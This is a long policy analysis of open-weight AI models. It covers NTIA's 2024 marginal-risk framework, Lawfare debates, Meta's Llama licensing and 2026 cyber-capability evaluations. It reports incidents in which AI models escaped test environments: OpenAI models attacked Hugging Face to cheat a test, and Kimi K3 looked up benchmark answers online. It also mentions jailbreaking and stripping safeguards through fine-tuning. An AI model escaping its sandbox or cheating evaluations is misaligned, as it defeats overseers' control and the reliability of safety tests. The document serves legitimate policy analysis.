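# Open-Weight AI Models: The 2024 NTIA Report and Policy Analysis in Lawfare

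## The 2024 NTIA report and its test for restricting open weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, Google, Mistral and other developers have released such models, though not always their best ones, while many of their competitors keep the parameters private and sell access. Open release spreads a useful technology widely, but developers cannot recall a model once they have released it, which matters if the model can help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the president on these models. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), recommended that the government monitor them and, for the time being, leave them unrestricted.

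Some of the later argument over open weights has appeared in Lawfare, a non-profit publication on national security law and policy. Its writers include its own editors and correspondents, and regular contributors such as current and former officials, practising lawyers, journalists and academics. They write under their own names and disagree with one another, so an article there presents its author's view rather than Lawfare's.

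### What weights are and what releasing them changes

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output using many numerical parameters called weights, which it learns from a very large number of examples during training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. With a closed model, only the developer holds them, and everyone else uses the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests and receive answers. A developer can also release a model partially or in stages, for example by publishing the weights but withholding the training data, or by giving the weights to vetted researchers some months before the public.

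Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights and costs far less than training a new model. *Open-Access AI*, a Lawfare article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), gives the example of retraining a general language model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals so that it writes lyrics in his style. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests.

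NTIA singled out three consequences of making weights public. First, outsiders can customise the model in ways its developer never intended, and some will remove the safeguards and share the altered copy. Second, the developer loses control of the model and cannot see who is using it. Removing the weights from Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing site, achieves little once people have copies, and Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Third, users can run the model on their own machines. This lets a hospital or bank use it without sending confidential data to the developer, but it also prevents the developer from seeing misuse.

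Users can also get around the safeguards on closed models, either by "jailbreaking" them (wording a request so that the model answers what it should refuse) or by fine-tuning them through an API, which some developers allow. But a developer who hosts the model can screen what users send and mix safety examples into the users' fine-tuning data. NTIA judged that these measures do not work reliably once the weights are released.

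### The executive order and its definition

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. It directed the secretary of commerce to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to report to the president on their risks, benefits and suitable policies for them. NTIA took on the work and, on 26 February 2024, invited the public's views in a Federal Register notice titled *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*. It received 332 responses. The agency also held two public events and published its report on 30 July 2024.

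The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, that have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health and safety. The order gave three examples: substantially helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities for powerful cyber attacks; and evading human control through deception. A model that meets this definition still counts if it has safeguards, which seems right given how easily users can remove them.

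NTIA had to work with this definition but clearly had doubts about the parameter count, which it treated in practice as a minimum of 10 billion. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about eight billion parameters, falls below that minimum, yet it beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools, which are models that work on proteins or DNA, have only hundreds of millions of parameters. The image generators that people use to make child sexual abuse material are also well below the minimum, so the definition misses some of the models with the strongest evidence of harm. NTIA suggested using numerical measures such as training compute only as a first filter. Evaluators would then consider the quality and confidentiality of the training data, performance on particular tasks, and the number of users, among other factors.

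### Marginal risk

NTIA assessed open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond closed models, other technology and weights already in circulation. The purpose was to avoid rules that fall harder on open weights than on alternatives with a similar balance of benefit and risk. A risk counts as marginal only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It is larger when a dual-use foundation model's weights are public than when the developer keeps them. If a closed model would give a user the same dangerous instructions for the same effort, the risk drops out.

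2. It is larger than the risk from technology outside the definition. That includes ordinary tools such as search engines, and it includes AI models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

3. It comes from future releases, over and above what existing open-weight models already make possible. No rule can recall weights that people have downloaded, so NTIA thought this condition mattered most for policies that would restrict availability.

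The agency cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another one. This caution is needed because, under the third condition, evaluators compare each new model with those already released, so a series of releases could each add little risk but together add a great deal. Under the second condition, if small models keep catching up with large ones, as Llama 3 8B did, less of the harm a large model can do will count as marginal, even though the harm itself will not have shrunk.

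NTIA also acknowledged a more basic problem with timing. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released. Their results provide a baseline but little information about unreleased models. Evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore arrive only after its release, too late for the restriction to prevent it.

### What NTIA found on weapons and cyber attacks

NTIA found that no 2024 model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. The marginal risk under the test's second condition was therefore roughly nil. NTIA thought this could change with models trained on confidential or carefully selected weapons data, or with better multi-step reasoning. It also doubted that information was the biggest barrier, since physically producing a weapon agent still takes expertise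 and laboratory equipment. It had a separate worry about biological design tools, because they might create new information, while language models mostly pass on what is available elsewhere.

The risk of cyber attacks was less hypothetical. NTIA cited a case in which Llama 2 may have helped attackers download other people's login credentials, and it noted that groups that attack regularly have the data to fine-tune a model for cyber attacks. It still called the marginal risk unclear, because attack tools such as Metasploit are already free online and hackers may not think it worth the time to rebuild their methods around a new model. Open models also help defenders. The threat-detection model SecurityBERT, for example, is a fine-tuned version of one. NTIA's best guess was that, in the near term, attackers would gain most in phishing and other forms of deception.

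In the consultation, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign states who were using ChatGPT, which it could do partly because it hosts the model. This supports keeping weights closed. But as NTIA pointed out, these hackers were using a closed model, which suggests that closing weights would not by itself deprive such people of AI.

### Three policies and the one NTIA chose

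Restricting weights was the most interventionist policy NTIA considered. The government could ban their publication, control their export, license the firms that receive them, or require staged release, in which access widens as the developer learns about the risks. Restrictions could keep models trained on biological data away from malicious users and prevent rival states from building on open models. But NTIA expected restrictions to slow safety research, reduce outside scrutiny of advanced models, and perhaps drive investment and talent abroad. They would also achieve little if other countries kept publishing comparable weights. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

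The government could instead accept openness, or promote it with subsidies and procurement rules. This approach would place the lightest regulatory burden on companies and give small firms and university researchers access to models they could not afford to train. But the government would be less able to understand emerging risks or prepare for them. If an open-weight model enabled a new biological or cyber attack, anyone from a foreign state to an amateur could use it.

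NTIA recommended a middle course in which the government continuously monitors open-weight models and keeps the power to restrict them. Monitoring gives the government time to hire experts and allows narrower intervention later, while the benefits of openness continue. It is also expensive. Reporting requirements burden small companies most and can expose proprietary information, and NTIA conceded that a badly run programme could use up public money without substantially reducing the risk.

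One argument for waiting was that a ban would cut off evidence about these models, since outside researchers need the weights to study them. This is a good argument but an incomplete one, because nobody can reverse a release that proves harmful, while a government can lift a restriction that proves needless. Monitoring is the better choice only if it reveals a danger before developers release the weights.

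NTIA formally concluded only that the evidence available in 2024 was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Some descriptions at the time were more favorable to open models. Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024), an interview with the agency's head, Alan Davidson, began by reporting that NTIA had decided open models "should be embraced". NTIA's own fact sheet (2024) presented the recommendations as supporting wide availability. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was closer to the report's wording. It observed that the Biden administration had neither endorsed restrictions nor ruled out later regulation.

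### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

The monitoring plan has three steps, and evidence collection starts with closed models. NTIA expected open-weight models to match the abilities of leading closed ones within months or years, so tests of closed models indicate what open-weight models may soon be able to do. It wanted the government to encourage audits of closed models and to require them where it has the authority. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers release the weights, with the results made public as far as possible. Officials would keep a file on each risk, including unlikely ones, listing one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses.

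Evaluating the evidence means comparing the indicators with the thresholds and measuring what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and reaching open-weight ones. If the runway is eight months, a government that needs a year to test, consult and legislate will act too late. NTIA did not predict the runway's length. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2024) thought that rising costs and growing secrecy might lengthen it.

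The government would act once a risk had crossed its thresholds and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It could then limit public access to hosted versions of a class of models or, in the extreme case, ban their distribution. It could also leave the weights unrestricted and intervene downstream, with controls on physical materials, better email filters against phishing, or tighter moderation of online platforms. NTIA thought that in many cases these downstream measures would reduce risk most. It did not examine in detail which laws would permit restricting weights. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks, so much of its plan is to build that capacity.

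### The monitoring template

An appendix shows how a decision might go, using the risk that foundation models enable more people to create a weapon and so raise the chance that someone within the country makes and uses one. The first of two indicators is the expertise a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, rated on four levels from a specialised doctorate to no special training. The second is how hard the materials are to get, ranging from heavily regulated suppliers, where buyers and sellers need licences, to a local shop. Subject-matter experts would estimate both by red-teaming the best open and closed models, that is, by trying to get dangerous help from them.

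Each pair of levels points to one or more responses:

- 0: do nothing
- 1: restrict open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model
- 2: restrict access to specific materials
- 3: place security controls on the fine-tuning of closed models through APIs with certain kinds of data, such as biological data

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
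|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that testers find the best closed model useful only to someone with a doctorate, and that suppliers of the materials are lightly regulated. The grid gives 0. Later, a new closed model can guide someone with a master's degree, and regulation of the materials hasn't changed. The grid now gives 1 or 2, so the responsible agency should consider restricting that class of models or the materials. If no open-weight model can do the same yet, the agency can decide during the runway, before one catches up. A new model could also change the other indicator by finding a method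 that needs only materials from less regulated sellers.

The grid includes restrictions on models as one of several responses, but never where only people with doctorates could make the weapon. Where the materials are already heavily regulated, restricting models is the only response listed, and only if hobbyists or untrained people could make the weapon. NTIA presented the grid as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists. The grid also does not fully apply the test for marginal risk, because Response 1 covers open and closed models together. A result of 1 therefore does not establish that open weights add any risk, and an agency would have to settle that separately before singling them out.

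### The monitoring plan after January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. It is unclear whether anyone in government formally adopted or abandoned NTIA's plan. Under the plan, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was to do much of the testing, but the institute's future was uncertain that spring. In the Lawfare podcast *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* (Frazier, Brooks and Patja, 2025), Brooks, former head of public policy at the developer Stability AI, described the institute as the government's monitoring capability. He wanted restrictions on models to be a last resort, and argued that without monitoring, legislators would react to each alarming release. His position is close to that of NTIA's report, though he did not mention it.

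The institute has continued testing open-weight models under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited President Trump's AI Action Plan in NIST's announcement.

Some of this work measures how far open-weight models trail the frontier. CAISI (2026) put a later open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that another Chinese model matched the cyber capabilities of a closed model only four months older. That assessment came out on 8 July, three weeks after the weights, which is the sequence NTIA had worried about. The centre and its British counterpart were earlier with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*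 (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. Both assessments compare a model with its rivals, but neither sets a level of capability at which the government would act. The second and third steps of NTIA's plan can't be carried out without such thresholds.

The Trump administration has also started a voluntary safety review of AI models, but has disclosed little about it. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the review apparently excludes open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that any reason for supervising the safety of closed models applies equally to open ones. A common reply is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can strip them within minutes. This is a partly valid objection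 to testing safeguards, but a much weaker one to testing capabilities, which NTIA's thresholds would have measured. A review of closed models alone could still give early warning about open ones if officials used its results for that purpose.

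## Meta's Llama and the comparison with open-source software

Meta has made the best-known case for releasing weights. It released its first LLaMA model in February 2023, Llama 2 that July, and Llama 3 and several updates in 2024. Fortune (2023) reported that by the time of Llama 2, the company already held that opening its models would make them safer. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, thought it would soon be obvious that open-sourcing AI "is just not wise".

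Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, compared Llama to Linux in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 letter that accompanied Llama 3.1. The Linux operating system runs most web servers and, through Android, most phones. Closed versions of Unix came first, but Linux, whose code anyone could read and improve, eventually outperformed and replaced many of them. Zuckerberg expected open models to overtake closed ones in the same way, and to be safer because many more people would examine them. LWN (2024), a news site for Linux developers, reprinted part of the letter and remarked that whether Llama is truly open source is "debatable at best".

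Nobel and colleagues argued in Lawfare in October 2024 that Llama should be called "open-access AI", because the term "open source" carries assumptions from software that don't hold for models whose developers publish only the weights. Lambert (2026) makes the same distinction in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, reserving "open source" for models released with their training data and code and listing Llama as open-weight.

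### The Llama 3.2 licence

The Open Source Initiative, which coined the term "open source", maintains a ten-clause Open Source Definition for software licences. Nobel and colleagues compared it with the licence for Llama 3.2, which Meta released in September 2024. They found that the licence satisfies Clauses 1, 3, 7 and 8, since users may redistribute the model, its parts and altered versions of it. It fails four others:

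- Clause 5 rules out discrimination between users. Meta requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence, which it can refuse.
- Clause 6 rules out discrimination between purposes. Meta has a list of banned uses.
- Clause 10 requires terms that stay the same whatever technology the code goes into. Meta's terms change when Llama is part of a larger product.
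- Clause 2 requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. Meta withholds the training data.

Meta could fix most of this by redrafting the licence, but to meet Clause 2 it would have to release more of what went into the model.

The 700 million user limit in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) covers all of a company's products, but only counts users in the calendar month before the model's release. A start-up that adopts Llama 3.2 and later passes 700 million users can therefore keep using that version, though it might need permission for the next one. At one point Nobel and colleagues describe the limit as applying to any product built on Llama that has more than 700 million users, and they conclude that Meta keeps a "chokehold" on viable competitors. The licence supports only a weaker claim, that Meta can refuse Llama to companies that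 are already very large.

The missing data is a more serious departure, and many other developers also withhold theirs. At about the same time, the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI. *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, summarises its requirements: the parameters, the complete source code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama doesn't meet them, and neither did any of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). There are exceptions elsewhere, and Lambert's examples include Pythia from EleutherAI and OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI.

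### Why weights alone do not allow a fork

Open-source software improves largely through two practices, pull requests and forks. A pull request is a change that an outsider offers to the original project. Intel and AMD regularly contribute code to Linux so that it runs well on their chips, and every other user benefits. A fork is a copy that a new group develops in its own direction. Apple was able to build Darwin, the system underneath macOS, from existing open-source projects because it had their source code.

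Nobel and colleagues argue that weights without data support neither outside contributions nor forks. A programmer can read a line of code and work out what changing it will do. Nobody can do that with a model's billions of weights, so an outsider cannot reliably show that a proposed change improves the model without the training data and the means to experiment with it. Anyone making a fork would also need to be able to retrain the model or alter its architecture, meaning the way its parameters interact. But the weights only suit the architecture that produced them, and nobody can reliably recover the data from them, because training discards much of the information. Outside engineers could not have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. They can still fine-tune a model, but this only adjusts what is already there, and they have to repeat the work when Meta releases a better one.

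This is mostly right, but it understates what outsiders can do. They can carry some of Llama's abilities into a model with a different architecture by training it on Llama's outputs, a technique called distillation. Meta's licence requires anyone who distributes a model trained this way to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Even if Meta released the training data, most people who wanted to fork Llama couldn't pay for the training run. No licence can make a frontier model as cheap to rebuild as Linux, which a hobbyist can rebuild on a home computer.

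### Innovation, safety and competition

Nobel and colleagues think openness helps innovation mainly in the products people build on a model. Goldman Sachs, AT&T and DoorDash have used Llama for tasks such as customer service, document review and coding. A company that runs Llama itself doesn't have to worry about OpenAI changing its prices or restricting its API. But if the model has a flaw that comes from its architecture or training data, the company can only work around it or ask Meta to fix it, much as it would with a closed model.

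The Lawfare analysis accepts part of Zuckerberg's argument about safety. Outsiders can test an open-weight model for bias and dangerous behaviour and publish what they find, while users of a closed model have to trust its developer. Finding the cause of a problem is harder. A model may overuse the word "delve" because its training text contained a lot of formal Nigerian English, but outsiders can only guess. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that open-source code becomes secure over many years of repairs, whereas newer models soon make a set of weights obsolete.

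Nobel and colleagues consider misuse the bigger danger and estimate that removing a model's safeguards costs less than $200. They also suggest that withholding the training data has an advantage, because a model that is harder to build on may be harder to misuse. This advantage is probably small, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards without the original training data. Withholding the data mainly hinders the few people who could afford to retrain a large model. Nobel and colleagues are also comparing open-weight models with fully open-source AI, so their argument doesn't show that open-weight models are safer than closed ones.

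Their conclusion on competition is also mixed. Smaller companies can build on Llama without paying to train a foundation model, but Meta decides what the next version will be. They compare this with Chromium, Google's open-source browser project. Brave and Microsoft's Edge have become repackaged versions of Chromium, which gives Google great influence over the web. But Google has kept that influence even though Chromium's source code is public and anyone may fork it, so releasing Llama's training data might do less for competition than they suggest.

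### Openness by component

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma abandon the division between open and closed in their longer article, *Untangling AI Openness*, published in the Wisconsin Law Review in 2026. They divide an AI system into eight components, each of which can be more or less open, and consider how the openness of each affects four goals: safety, innovation and economic growth, democratic access and control, and national security and global leadership. The resulting matrix shows that opening a component can serve one goal and harm another. For instance, publishing Llama's training data would help outsiders trace a bias to its source, but it would also help a foreign rival build a competing model.

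The table below applies the eight components to Llama 3.2. The entries are based on the licence and the facts above, and are not the article's own ratings.

| Component | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|
| Compute | Meta controls the computers used for training; users supply their own to run the model |
| Data | Closed |
| Source code | Partly open: Meta supplies code for running and fine-tuning the model, but not the full training method |
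| Model weights | Open to download, with conditions |
| System prompts (standing instructions to the model) | Whoever runs the model writes them |
| Operational control and records | Each operator controls its own copy and any records of its use |
| Application layer | Open to most developers, except for banned uses and the largest companies |
| Human layer (the people who build the system) | Mostly closed: Meta's staff develop the model, and outsiders cannot contribute to the original |

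Llama is thus more open in the components that matter for using a model than in those that matter for making the next one, a difference that a single label would hide. Judging openness by component also gives policymakers more options than allowing or banning open models, and the article discusses liability, competition law, intellectual property, trade rules and government support.

Nobel and colleagues criticise NTIA's 2024 report for considering almost nothing but weights. The criticism is a little unfair, since the executive order had asked about models with widely available weights. NTIA also had a good reason to concentrate on weights, because having them matters far more than seeing the training data to someone who wants a model's help with a cyber attack. The matrix is more useful for questions about competition and public control, where the other components matter more, but it doesn't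 settle how important each goal should be.

### ChatBIT and the limits of a licence

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions, by adding their own parameters to an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They had described the work in a paper that June. The six researchers came from three institutions, two of which were under the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body.

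Meta's licence prohibited military use. In a statement quoted in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024), the company called the role of one "outdated" American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing and how fast Chinese firms were releasing their own open models. Meyer noted that it was unclear whether anyone was using ChatBIT. The Foundation for American Innovation nevertheless described it as "deployed".

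Three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He listed partners including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, and said that Scale AI was fine-tuning Llama for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities, which are similar to ChatBIT's intended uses. Meyer doubted that the announcement was a response to the report, despite the timing, because Meta could hardly have arranged so many partnerships in a few days. The exception moved Llama further from the Open Source Definition, because permission for military work now depended on which government the user served.

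The episode shows that a licence provides little security once the weights are public, though it helps Meta manage its commercial relationships. If a user breaks the terms of the Llama 3.2 licence, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. Disputes go to the courts of California. These sanctions matter to an American company with assets and a reputation to protect, but very little to a military laboratory in China. Meta also has to learn of a breach before it can act, and this one came to light because the researchers had published a paper about it.

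Some commentators thought the episode was minor. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* dismissed the early 2023 model as "ancient by AI standards" and warned policymakers against overreacting when China had its own models that matched or surpassed American ones. The Foundation for American Innovation was also unworried by this case, noting that DeepSeek-V2.5 already rivalled a much larger Llama 3 model. The old Llama weights therefore probably added little risk under NTIA's marginal risk test.

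The foundation was more worried about what Meta would release next. It argued that publishing the weights of a much more capable model would let China catch up with the state of the art overnight. Michael McCaul, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited ChatBIT in support of the ENFORCE Act, a bill on export controls for AI. Zuckerberg had already argued in his letter that closing models would not keep them from China, because its spies are skilled and a model fits on a thumb drive. But stealing a model takes effort and can fail, and companies can improve their security, while anyone can download a model whose weights are public.

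### Meta's position in 2026

Meta has since become more selective. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, which Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, read as a possible retreat. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called a clean break with the Llama family, whose reception had been middling. Zuckerberg promised that some later Muse models would be open. People who had downloaded Llama could keep using it, but they could not continue developing the model family as developers can with a software fork. This supports Nobel and colleagues' main argument (2024).

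Meta returned to open weights in August. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported that Meta had released one open-weight model and planned more, and that Zuckerberg wanted lower US barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. Meta also released Muse Glimmer that month, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. The copy of Meta's model card in arpecious's *Optime 30B*, a Hugging Face page, lists Glimmer's licence as Apache 2.0. This standard open-source licence has no user limit or list of banned purposes, so Glimmer avoids three of the four faults that Nobel and colleagues found in Llama's terms.

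The larger release came on 15 October, when Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. It is the existing Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), and outsiders can train it further. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many but not all developers use the model for free. Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the company's own thresholds for release. The weights were available before the full evaluation report.

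*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Meta now publishes the weights of some capable models but withholds those of its strongest, a policy very different from Zuckerberg's hope in 2024 that open Llama models would lead the industry.

Meta's claim to the most capable American open-weight model did not last long either. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind, although the Foundation for American Innovation had predicted in 2024 that chip export controls would widen America's lead.

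## Kimi K3 and the arguments about misuse and dependence

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an upgrade of Kimi K3, which brought Chinese open weights close to the best closed models in the summer of 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), it trailed two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but beat the others the company tested. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis largely confirmed these results, though K3 stated falsehoods more often than its predecessor. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when its weights came out.

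K3 was much further behind in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, tested it on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged about 76%, as The Decoder noted. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, while the leading models did so for about half of the flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading models. But K3 did complete the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

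### Uren on misuse and defence

Tom Uren, who writes the cybersecurity newsletter Seriously Risky Business, discussed K3 in Lawfare three days before its weights came out. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) argued that open weights will spread dangerous capabilities and that defenders need open-weight models. He used the same incident to support both points. That month, an autonomous AI system had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and OpenAI (2026) then disclosed that the intrusion came from one of its own model evaluations. In Uren's account, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had turned off the models' safeguards to see how capable they were.

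Uren expects that members of the public will soon have models that can do what OpenAI's did in the incident, with no safeguards to restrain them. His reasons are that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months and that people can quickly remove their safeguards.

Uren's prediction is plausible, but it may take longer to come true than he implies. One of the models involved was unreleased and more capable than anything on the market, so a lag measured against public models understates the wait. Removing safeguards also makes less difference to an attacker who can jailbreak a hosted model. A smaller incident soon gave the prediction some support. K3 itself drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

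Uren's argument about defence concerns how Hugging Face investigated the incident. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with leading closed models, through their APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems. Uren concludes that the United States should not ban foreign open-weight models outright, because they are cheap, private and good enough at security work.

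Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident, but added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Closed developers could solve part of the problem by giving trusted defenders less restricted access. Anthropic and OpenAI already do this for some security firms and researchers, through programmes called Glasswing and Daybreak. But such a programme does little for a company that isn't enrolled when it is attacked, and even an enrolled company has to send its logs to somebody else. This is a single case, but it shows a benefit of open weights that hosted models can't easily match.

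### Evidence on weapons and cyber attacks since 2024

NTIA found in 2024 that no model gave more help with weapons than the internet already did. A year later that finding looked less secure for biology. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) report in the Lawfare article *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models showed biological expertise often exceeding that of human experts. Bloomfield and his co-authors thought the models probably still lacked critical skills for making weapons, but that this might change soon.

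The disclosures bear on only part of NTIA's reasoning. A model that outperforms experts may well offer more than a search engine, but NTIA had also doubted that information was the main obstacle. The disclosures also provide little direct evidence about open weights. The closest evidence is an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by the non-profit SaferAI, which appears in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set. That is a real difference from closed models with working safeguards, and it meets the first condition of NTIA's marginal risk test more clearly than anything available in 2024. The evaluation doesn't show how much an untrained person could do with the model's help.

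The evidence on hacking is stronger and has accumulated quickly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. KrASIA reported that Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks of security checks and at first limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users. In October, the research group Epoch AI described on its page *Open-weight models* a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

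There is less evidence of actual attacks using open-weight models. Axios also reported that researchers at the security firm Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack may not have involved open weights, because an open-source agent is a program that can call a closed model. The tests since 2024 are much stronger evidence of what open-weight models can do than of how often attackers choose them.

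### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce the danger before release. Its K3.1 Pro, announced on 23 October, is K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model to perform tasks. The model became better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. It removed both and kept the general coding work. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

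Moonshot then compared versions on its in-house test of exploiting real flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is valuable because developers rarely publish such comparisons. It shows that filtering training data can reduce a model's hacking skill somewhat without ruining it for ordinary programming. But the new training had raised the score by 57 points, and filtering lowered it by fewer than ten, about a sixth of the gain. Most of the skill seems to come with general coding ability, which no developer wants to remove.

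The scores do not show that the reduction will last. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on security material, and Moonshot's test did not measure how much it would cost to restore the missing points this way. The scores also do not show that 81% is safe. Moonshot's principle sets the limit by what other models can do, so the permitted level rises whenever a competitor's model improves. NTIA's third condition has the same weakness, because K3.1 Pro adds little marginal risk if DeepSeek's open model already does better.

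### Measuring the runway

There are now several estimates of NTIA's policymaking runway, the time a capability takes to pass from closed models to open-weight ones. AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. Epoch AI published a cyber estimate in October and a general one in May, and Raschka's general estimate dates from December. Uren cites the AISI paper but misdescribes its comparison. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from June, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and matched them with older closed models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

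| Date (2026) | What the estimate covers | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
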